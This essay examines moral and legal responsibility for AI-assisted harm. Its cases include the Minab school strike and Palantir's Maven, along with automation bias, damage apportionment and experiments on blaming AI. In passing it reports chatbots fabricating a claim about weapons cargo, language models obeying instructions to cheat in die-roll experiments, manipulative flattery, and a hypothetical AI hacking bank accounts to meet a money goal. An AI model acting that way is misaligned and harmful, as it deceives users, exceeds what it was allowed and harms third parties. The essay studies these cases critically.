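### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156. Iran's ambassador to the UN said that at least 175 people had died, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* Iranian state media gave a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

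Within days, many people suspected that Anthropic's Claude had been involved. American forces had reportedly used Claude when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what part AI had played in the strikes.

The main targeting software in the war was a different product, the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Guardian essay *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026) describes how it works, using Palantir's demonstrations and training material for military users. Maven brings satellite images, sensor data and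 intelligence reports into one program, where officers previously had to use eight or nine. Image-recognition software detects objects and gives each a confidence score. With three clicks, an analyst can turn a detection into a possible target, which then moves across columns on a screen as it passes each stage of review. Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit the target, and an officer chooses from them.

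Palantir added language models in late 2024, mainly so that analysts could search and summarise reports in plain English. Baker says this is all Claude does in Maven, and that no language model detects targets or matches weapons to them. If so, Claude very probably did not select the school. An analyst could still have read a Claude summary of a report on the site, but no public evidence shows that anyone did.

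### An outdated database entry

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that it got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an outdoor play area is visible from 2017. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, which the military used for targeting, still listed the building as a military site.

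At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded remarks about it in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked the agency about these flaws, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor that human analysts were to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base was probably a "deliberate" target, one of many on a list that the military had compiled over decades and that its lawyers review. In the last day or two before a strike, people check each target again and, if they notice something odd, can request software that compares old and new satellite images.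 Nobody had established whether they requested the comparison at Minab.

Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That may be true of software told to search, but it doesn't show that the software in use that day made the mistake less likely.

### Baker's argument about speed

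Baker also blames people, but he means those who spent years making the targeting process faster. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 people worked on targeting. In later army exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each of the 20 soldiers. Baker thinks the time the military saved was the time in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. He argues that blaming Claude, or AI in general, gives the people who made these choices "a place to hide".

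A US Air Force officer's study of the 2003 war offers some evidence for the value of delay. When British officers led a shift at the air operations centre, they reconsidered risks more methodically, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents or significant civilian damage. But the British also worked under stricter rules about what they could attack, so their slower pace may not explain the difference.

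The pace of the actual war was also well below 1,000 decisions an hour. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had divided the targets equally and started from nothing that morning, each would have had nearly half an hour per target, which is enough time for an internet search. The number of people who did this work is not public, and most of the targets had been on lists for years. So lack of time may matter less than the fact that apparently nobody was assigned to check public sources.

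One of Baker's examples supports the same conclusion. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had used outdated maps to locate the building they meant to hit. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not show it, and each reviewer relied on the previous reviewer's check. The intended building was the only target the CIA proposed during the war, so having too many targets can't fully explain the error. Outdated records can lead to deaths even without AI and at a slower pace than in Iran, but Maven lets an army act on more such errors in a day.

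### What investigators have found since

A preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault by mid-March, Michigan Public reports. The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. The report was still unpublished on 23 October. A week earlier, Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to delay it until after the midterm elections.

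Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike comes from leaks. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. They described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

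The officials also said that the Defense Department teams that try to prevent civilian deaths had lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody on any of the teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and they have reportedly caught some. These features show that such a check was technically possible, and the Pentagon could have asked for it earlier. Like OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge, they are not an admission of fault.

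Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has reason to stress this, but the claim comes from CNN. If it is right, the commanders cannot claim they had no way of knowing the intelligence was out of date.

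The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission concluded that American forces had intentionally targeted the school building, and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door. The forces could have targeted the building without knowing that it was a school, and the mission based its case on recklessness. It found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and did not do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond mere negligence".

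The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, but a Tomahawk missile hit the school, and ProPublica points out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Trump later said nobody would ever be able to say what happened. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

The leaks complicate the claim that humans and not AI were to blame. People can be at fault for relying on software to do a task it was not doing. The Pentagon also hasn't published its findings, so how much Maven's recommendation contributed remains uncertain. The site was already on the military's lists, and planners might have chosen it for the first day even without the recommendation.

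### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. In March, people briefed on the Minab inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they still did not know who had failed to verify the data. The candidates include the analyst who could have followed up his remarks, the managers of two databases that did not exchange information, the planners, the lawyers, the commander who approved the target and the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams.

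In the problem of many hands, several people may each be somewhat to blame, but outsiders can't tell who they are, and each can point to somebody else who should have caught the mistake. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame. Thompson wanted to judge officials one by one, by what each contributed and what each could have known. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how little that person may have known. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets off individuals who could have acted differently.

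His approach works less well when everyone behaves reasonably by the standards of their own job. An analyst may reasonably assume that the planners will see her note, while the planners reasonably assume that the database is up to date. The fault then lies in how the organisation connects their work. Somebody usually had the authority to fix that. An organisation that knows its databases don't match can be to blame for not fixing them, even if no single employee did anything very wrong. It also owes an explanation and compensation to the victims' families, who should not have to work out which office made the mistake.

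### Automation bias

People tend to trust automated aids too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that announced when something needed attention. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the computer was only usually right.

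When the computer failed to report a problem, students using the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without one. The computer also sometimes gave instructions that the gauges showed were wrong, and students followed them in about 65% of cases.

Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead even experts. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

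The staff who expected Maven to flag old records seem to have made the same kind of mistake as the students who stopped watching their gauges. The comparison depends on anonymous accounts of what the staff believed, and targeting differs from a laboratory task. But if the accounts are accurate, the mistake is a common human one, which partly excuses an individual analyst.

Automation bias makes an employee's mistake understandable, but it gives the institution much less of an excuse. Researchers have studied the bias for decades, so whoever designs the procedure can foresee such mistakes. An army, for example, could tell staff exactly what the software doesn't check, slip known errors into training exercises, or have somebody assess a target before seeing the software's recommendation.

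### The nearest human

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had also made the targeting decision in Minab. These statements address the fear that a machine chose to bomb a school, and they direct attention to whoever gave the final approval.

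That person may be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame when a complex system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the machinery had sent the signal to close it. Official accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

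An officer who approves a strike from a file that looks complete may have the authority to refuse but see nothing in the file that gives him a reason to. If the Pentagon punished only him, the databases, staffing and pace of work would stay the same. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person has enough time, independent information and permission to say no.

People can also use Elish's idea to excuse too much. A safety driver who watches videos instead of the road has more control than a night operator with a misleading panel. If CNN's report about the warnings is right, the commanders who bypassed them were not in a moral crumple zone. Whether someone deserves the blame depends on what they could have found out and done, and we can't tell that just from their being the last person in the process.

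### When "AI error" is accurate

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Minab strike, *Incident 1492*, lists both Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated. An automatic classifier gave "AI" as the main cause. A September article (Erfan, 2026) made a similar claim in its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but its text describes old intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on Maven.

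Labels like these hide the people who cut Central Command's team from ten to one and ordered an overwhelming first day of attacks. The labels also suggest the wrong remedy. A model can work correctly and still give a wrong answer when its data is wrong, so a more accurate model would not have helped if it received the same outdated record and nobody asked it to look for a school.

For the same reason, figures on Maven's accuracy have little bearing on Minab. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data from a 2024 report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. At Minab, Maven did not have to recognise the school in a photograph, because it had received an entry that listed the site as military.

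"AI error" is a fair description when a system produces a false claim that its inputs did not support, and people act on it. Torpey reports that a special operations analyst received a fabricated claim from a chatbot that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The American military nearly boarded the ship. The term is accurate here because the falsehood came from the model, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. The analyst and everyone who passed the claim on were still responsible for checking it.

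AI can also contribute to a death without making an error. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 night raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were farm workers driving home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim.

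If Shabibi is right, Maven correctly identified a vehicle, and without Maven the men might have got home. If Barakat is telling the truth, the fatal mistake was a person's judgement that the people inside were a threat. In that case, Maven was a cause in fact of the deaths even though it worked as its makers intended.

An institution can also protect itself by denying that its software was wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Much of that money had never been missing. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions, insisted for years that Horizon was reliable. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence that they did not, so the victims had to find evidence of Horizon's errors.

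### Whether delegation reduces responsibility

The strike on Minab seems to have been a failure of care, since nothing suggests that anyone wanted to hit a school. Other institutions might use a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people behave worse when they delegate to a machine.

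In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as which number to report for each roll. When they only had to set a goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, 12 to 16% were honest.

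The difference between rules and goals suggests that vagueness tempts people to cheat. Someone who writes "report a six whenever the die shows a one" can see that it is a lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about how the machine will make that profit. In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people. They did not consistently ask for cheating more often from models than from people. But the models usually carried out instructions to cheat fully, while most of the human agents refused. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat reduced their cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

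The participants were individuals playing for small sums with no visible victim, so the percentages don't apply to a bank or an army. But the experiments do identify a safeguard that organisations could lose. A manager who wants something dishonest done normally has to find an employee willing to do it, and some employees refuse, complain or leave. If a model does the work, the manager needs fewer people to agree.

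People can also reduce the blame they receive by delegating a decision. In a 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one participant could divide money unfairly or pass the decision to another. When the second person made the unfair choice, the others mostly punished that person rather than the one who had delegated. The experiment doesn't show whether they assigned blame correctly, but the result gives institutions a reason to delegate decisions they expect to be unpopular.

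There is a good argument that delegation sometimes lowers responsibility. Nobody can check everything, and a hospital director who buys well-tested software and trains staff to use it is less responsible if the software fails in a way no one could have predicted. This applies to the director as an individual, because she has less control over each decision and knows less about it.

This defence is much weaker for the hospital, which chose to delegate, decided how much checking to require and benefits from the time saved. The law already lets organisations hire others to perform some duties while still holding the organisations responsible for them. In many countries, an employer who hires a contractor to keep a workplace safe remains liable if the contractor does it badly. Similarly, an army may use software to help verify a military target, but if the software does not check whether a building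 has become a school, the army still has a duty to do so.

Delegating decisions to a system can increase an institution's responsibility. If an institution sets a goal, such as a number of targets or a level of profit, and has reason to expect that the system will reach it by harming people, it is responsible for setting the goal as well as for each harmful decision. It is also more to blame if it prefers not to know how the system gets its results. The Pentagon could make itself less open to that criticism by publishing its report on Minab, including what Maven's users believed the software was checking and who had told them so.

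## How blame is divided among several parties

When several people contribute to a death, each can say that somebody else did worse. The planners of the strike on Minab could blame the database, and OpenAI could blame the police in Tumbler Ridge. Such replies often assume that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that any blame one party bears leaves less for the others.

### Whether responsibility is a fixed sum

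Michael Zimmerman, the philosopher who denied that another person's free act reduces anyone's responsibility, argued against this assumption in a second article from 1985. He compared it to treating responsibility as a pie, where everyone gets a smaller slice as more people share it. Some philosophers now call this the pie fallacy. On their view, how responsible someone is for a death depends on what he did, how freely he did it, what he knew or should have known, and how his act led to the death, and none of these changes because someone else is also responsible.

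A person can be fully responsible for a harm without being solely responsible for it. Suppose a man plans a shooting for weeks and kills a stranger, and everyone considers him fully responsible. A year later, a journalist discovers that a chatbot had praised his plan and that staff at the chatbot's company had read the conversation and done nothing. The company also bears some responsibility, but it is hard to see how the discovery could make the man less responsible, since his reasons for acting have not changed. Likewise, his guilt does not reduce the company's responsibility.

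The discovery would matter if it revealed something new about him. If the chatbot had convinced him that the stranger was about to kill him, he would be less to blame, because he misunderstood what he was doing. He would have the same excuse if a fever had caused the belief, and nobody else would be more to blame as a result.

Philosophers who deny that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided still disagree about harms that need two contributions. Imagine that two vandals, unaware of each other, each roll a boulder onto an empty footbridge at the same moment, and the bridge is destroyed. If either boulder was heavy enough to destroy it, each vandal did everything a lone vandal would have done, and neither seems less responsible because the other also acted. If it took both boulders, some philosophers think each vandal is less responsible, because his act was only part of what destroyed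 the bridge. Zimmerman thinks it makes no difference. The effect of any act depends on other conditions, such as gravity and a clear path, and he sees no reason why it should matter that one of those conditions was another person's act.

A chatbot's words can hurt a third person only through a user, so they resemble the boulder that was too light by itself. Someone who disagrees with Zimmerman can therefore argue that a chatbot company is less responsible for a killing than the killer is because the company contributed less, not because blaming the killer leaves less blame for the company.

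### How courts divide damages

Damages, unlike blame, are a fixed sum. A family that has lost $3 million should not collect $3 million from each of three defendants, so a court needs a rule for who pays. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full amount from any one defendant, who may then try to recover some of it from the others. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and if one has no money, the family goes without that share. After a shooting, the killer is usually dead or in prison and can rarely pay much, so the choice between these rules may decide whether a company pays for all of the harm or a small part of it.

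A jury can assign more of the responsibility to a party that failed to prevent an attack than to the attackers. In 1993 Islamist militants bombed the car park under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring about 1,000. In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority, the public agency that owned the buildings, 68% responsible and the bombers 32%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Authority Faulted in Trade Center Blast*. The agency asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict and argued that its share should be 20% at most. Judge Nicholas Figueroa refused in *Steering Committee v Port Auth* (2007), pointing out that the agency's own planning office had warned in 1985 of a bombing in that car park.

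The jury's number mattered because under New York law, a defendant with half of the fault or less pays only its share of the compensation for pain and suffering. It may still have to pay for all of the economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. A defendant with more than half of the fault may have to pay everything. Sebok (2008), in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims ... to Recover Massive Damages*, gives the example of $100 million in damages, half of it for pain and suffering. The Port Authority would owe the whole $100 million with 68% of the fault, but with the 20% it had argued for, it would owe $50 million for economic losses and $10 million for pain and suffering.

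An appeals court upheld the division in 2008. Sebok explains that the court only had to decide whether the verdict was manifestly unreasonable, and that people's opinions of the verdict may depend on whether they care more about fully compensating victims or about making each wrongdoer pay only for its own part. New York's highest court overturned the division in 2011, ruling that the agency was not liable at all because governmental immunity protected its decisions about policing, as JURIST's *New York court* (2011) reports.

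A judge divided blame in a similar way after Devin Kelley shot and killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017. The US Air Force had convicted Kelley of assaulting his wife and stepson but had not told the FBI, so a shop's background check did not stop him from buying the rifle. Judge Xavier Rodriguez found the government 60% responsible, according to the Texas Tribune's *Federal judge finds U.S. government inaction mostly to blame for Sutherland Springs* (2021), and Kelley 40%, according to CBN's *Judge: Air Force Mostly at Fault in 2017 Massacre at a Texas Church*. In 2022 he ordered the Air Force to pay more than $230 million (Texas Tribune, *Air Force ordered to pay $230 million to Sutherland Springs shooting survivors*). The government appealed, then agreed in 2023 to settle for $144.5 million.

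These percentages make more sense as a judgement about who had a duty to prevent the harm, and how easily they could have done so, than as a measure of wickedness. A clerical failure is not worse than murdering 26 people. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge could compare the company to the Air Force, because both had information about a future killer and did not pass it on. But the law required the Air Force to report the conviction within 15 days, whereas OpenAI denies that it had any duty to report the account.

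Some courts won't divide damages between a careless defendant and a deliberate criminal. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Florida ruled on a case in which an unknown attacker had shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park. It held that the businesses responsible for security there could not reduce the damages they owed by assigning some of the fault to the attacker, because they should have guarded against that kind of crime. In 2023 Florida's legislature told juries to consider the criminal's fault in such suits against property owners. If the older rule still covers companies that sell products, OpenAI could not use the gunman's guilt to reduce any damages it owes in the Florida State University cases.

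California limits what each defendant owes to its share of the fault, but only for part of the damages. Suppose a jury there values a widow's lost income at $1 million and the loss of her husband's companionship at $10 million, and assigns 80% of the fault to the killer and 20% to a chatbot company. The company would owe all of the $1 million but only a fifth of the $10 million, for a total of $3 million. If the killer had no money, the widow could not collect the other $8 million.

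### A formula for degrees of responsibility

Juries choose their percentages without a formula. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed one for something narrower, which is how close an act came to making the difference by itself. Their formula is

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act was not a cause at all, the score is 0.

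Suppose 11 people vote and one candidate wins 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so every vote fails the but-for test. But each vote would have been decisive if five others had switched, making the result 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate had instead won 6 to 5, k would be 0 for each of the six in the majority, and each would score 1. The five who voted for the loser would score 0.

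These scores add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. The formula doesn't require them to add up to 1, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Now suppose that an attacker needed one fact for his plan and got it from both a language model and a website. Either source was enough, so the attack would still have happened without the model's answer. Removing the website would make the attack depend on the model. That is one change, so k is 1 and the model scores 1/2. The website also scores 1/2, for the same reason. The attacker scores 1, because the attack would not have happened if he had decided against it.

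If he had read the same fact in nine other places, the model's score would fall to 1/10. This gives some mathematical support to the argument that a chatbot contributes little when it repeats widely available information. But the score stays above 0 as long as he used the model's answer.

The model's score is less clear if he read only its answer but would have opened the website had the model refused. The website scores 0 because it played no part in what happened. The model scores 1 if we hold fixed that he never opened the website, since without the model he would not have known what he needed. Someone could object that this comparison is unrealistic, because he would have opened the website after a refusal. If we rule it out for that reason, we have to imagine that the website did not exist, and the model's score drops to 1/2.

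Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that the answer depends on how one describes the situation, and considers this an advantage. People can agree on the definition and argue about which description fits the facts, as lawyers already do. For a chatbot company, much of that argument would be about what the user would have done if the chatbot had refused.

Oddly, the formula also gives a source a higher score when its contribution was not enough by itself than when it was. If the attacker had needed two facts, one from the model and one from the website, each source would score 1, because the attack would have depended on both. Some philosophers think this is backwards. In the footbridge example, each vandal scores 1/2 if his boulder could have destroyed the bridge alone, but 1 if both boulders were needed. Critics suspect that the formula seems plausible for elections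 only because people already think of responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided.

Chockler and Halpern admit another weakness in their measure. Someone whose vote decides an election by 100 to 99 scores 1, just like someone who casts the only vote, though responsibility seems more spread out in the larger election. They mention the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, as a possible remedy. It is calculated by listing every order in which the contributors could arrive one at a time, and crediting whoever completes a set sufficient for the outcome in each order. For the attacker who read the same fact in a model's answer and on a website, there are six possible orders. The attacker completes the set in four, the model in one and the website in one, so the attacker gets 2/3 and each source gets 1/6. These shares do add up to 1, so the Shapley value is better suited to dividing damages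 than to measuring blame.

### What the formula leaves out

Bobby McDonald ran for the council in Walton, Kentucky, and tied with his opponent at 669 votes each. Ten minutes before the polls closed, his wife had called to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he told her not to bother. Lagnado and Gerstenberg use this story to introduce the psychology of responsibility in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*. Assuming she would have voted for him, her absence gets the highest possible responsibility score for the tie. McDonald did not blame her, because she had been working extra hours and studying to be a nurse.

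The degree of responsibility doesn't account for what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting, given what they believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame based on what they believed, but could have a great deal if the calculation uses what they ought to have believed.

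Even this version doesn't account for how bad the outcome is. Suppose a company's reviewers read some violent messages and should see a 1 in 70 chance that calling the police would prevent an attack that would otherwise happen. Their degree of blame for staying silent is 1/70, whether the attack kills one person or 50. Under Judge Hand's test for carelessness, which includes the size of the loss, a person can be at fault for taking a small risk of a massacre.

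Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left intentions and the alternatives a person had out of their formula. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to decide whether he acted wrongly, one also has to ask what else he could have done. The formula also leaves out duty. A man might get a map of the town from a librarian who doesn't know him, and the same map from a chatbot after describing his plan to it. If he used both maps, the librarian and the chatbot would each score 1/2, though only the chatbot had been warned. The formula can be used to measure a party's causal role, but not to measure complicity or decide who should pay.

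### How people assign cause and blame

Chockler and Halpern's formula works better as a description of how people judge responsibility. In one experiment, members of a team counted triangles, and participants judged how responsible each member was for the team's result. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that the formula predicted these judgements better than the but-for test or a measure of how far off each member's count was.

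More recent experiments include an AI system among the parties. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They rated each party on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45.

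In a second study, the ratings reversed when the user ordered the hacking. Participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47, although the AI still carried out the theft. A third study swapped the roles, so that the AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts. Participants rated the person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. They apparently blame a machine less than a human for the same decision, though they still blame it substantially.

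The fourth study, with 159 participants, added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests showed that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company never ran the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. They rated the user lower than participants in the second study had, mainly when he had only asked for money, while the ratings of the AI hardly changed. One might have expected the user's ratings to rise in that case, because the new story added that he had left the system unsupervised. But Carro and Lagnado recruited participants for the two studies separately, and the groups' average ages were 38 and 46, so part of the drop could reflect differences between the participants.

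A fifth study left out the company and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, his average rating for blame fell from 50 to 28 and his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, even though his actions were the same. The AI's rating as a cause fell much less, from 80 to about 69 for the language model and 78 for the tool.

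People don't always judge machines and humans differently. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), gave 298 participants a story about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after contacting a mental health service. The therapist was a chatbot for some participants and a man on a helpline for others. In different versions, the therapist was caring, followed a script or was uncaring. Participants also rated the therapist's superior, who had designed the chatbot or trained the man, and the clinician who had recommended the service.

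Participants rated the chatbot and the man about equally as causes and as targets of blame. When the man was uncaring, they blamed him much more than the person who had trained him, but when the chatbot was uncaring, they blamed it and its designer about equally. One participant wrote that the designer "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives". Overall, the parties in the chatbot story got more blame than those in the helpline story, which is further evidence that people don't divide a fixed amount of blame. However, each version of the story had only about 50 readers, so ratings that appeared equal may in fact differ.

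Participants in these experiments judged other people's disasters, but in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people, most of them young, about manipulation they might encounter themselves. The participants compared manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in 11 situations and discussed who was responsible for the manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot supplied academic references that seemed to be invented, 13 named the model and 11 the company.

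Six participants held the user responsible when a chatbot flattered the user excessively. One said users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. This is a small number in a small study, and the participants were talking about users in general, not themselves. But flattery was one of the forms of manipulation that participants most often failed to notice, so failing to resist it is a poor reason to blame users. Another participant thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". If many people react that way, a one-line warning could protect a company's reputation without making its chatbot any safer.

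### Whether to trust these judgements

Such intuitions are arguably evidence. Hart and Honoré thought that the law's idea of a cause comes largely from common sense, so what ordinary people call a cause has some bearing on what counts as one in law. The participants also responded to factors that matter in most theories of responsibility. They blamed a user who ordered a crime far more than one who made an innocent request, and they thought a developer could foresee harm better than its chatbot could.

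But some of these judgments look mistaken. Describing an AI system as two components gives no new information about what the user knew, wanted or did, yet it nearly halved his blame. If the critics of the pie are right, this drop cannot be justified. People may have a rough sense that the total blame is limited, even though their ratings don't add up to 100.

The effect of naming a careless developer is harder to dismiss. Someone who buys a product usually assumes that its maker has tested it. Learning that this maker had skipped the tests could have reminded participants that the user had been let down too and had less reason to expect a theft. In that case, they blamed him less because they had learned something about his situation. A user who ordered the theft has no such excuse, and his blame ratings fell less.

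When a new fact seems to change how much someone is to blame, one can test that intuition by asking whether the fact changes the person's control, knowledge or duties. If it does, the intuition may be sound. If it only adds more culprits, it should not lower anyone's blame, though it can still affect how much each of them pays.

Blame for the AI itself is the most doubtful of these judgements, because a language model may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. Participants gave it average scores of up to 78, but some may have meant only that it malfunctioned, as people blame a faulty boiler for a cold house. Shi and colleagues argue that accountability should rest with human organisations, whatever users think. Their participants' answers cannot show whether that is right.

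### What juries might do with them

No jury appears to have decided yet how to divide responsibility for a killing between a chatbot company and the killer. When one does, it will have to make the percentages add up to 100, which the participants in these experiments did not do. It also can't assign a percentage to the model, because a model is not a legal person and has no money. Jurors who mostly blame the AI will have to put that blame on somebody else. The experiment with the therapists suggests that some would put it on the developer, though nobody seems to have tested this with mock juries.

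Lawyers can take advantage of how people divide blame. A company has reason to mention everyone else who might have prevented an attack, such as parents, teachers, police and gun sellers. It may also gain from describing its product as a chain of separate systems, because that made study participants blame the user less without making them blame any person more. The victims' lawyers would do better to describe one product and one company that controlled it.

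Jurors may also choose percentages to produce the payout they want. In the World Trade Center case, the victims' lawyer told the jury, "I implore you to find at least 51 percent", because the Port Authority would have to pay everything if its share of the blame was more than half. The agency complained that this invited a verdict based on the payment rule instead of the facts. A juror who wants injured people to get full compensation has a reason to choose 51% over 49%, even if the evidence supports either equally well.

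We can't tell from the experiments how large these effects would be in court. Carro and Lagnado's participants earned about £1 for reading a short story about stolen money, while jurors hear both sides for days or weeks, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the evidence. Real verdicts also vary. The jury in New York put most of the fault on a careless agency, while jurors in a 1991 California case about an assault outside a bar put 75% on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim.

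Judges could make jurors less likely to treat blame as a fixed total by asking them for two separate decisions. Jurors would first decide, for each party alone, whether it had acted wrongly and whether its conduct had contributed to the harm. They would then assign percentages, and the judge would explain that these divide the damages and do not rank the parties by moral fault.
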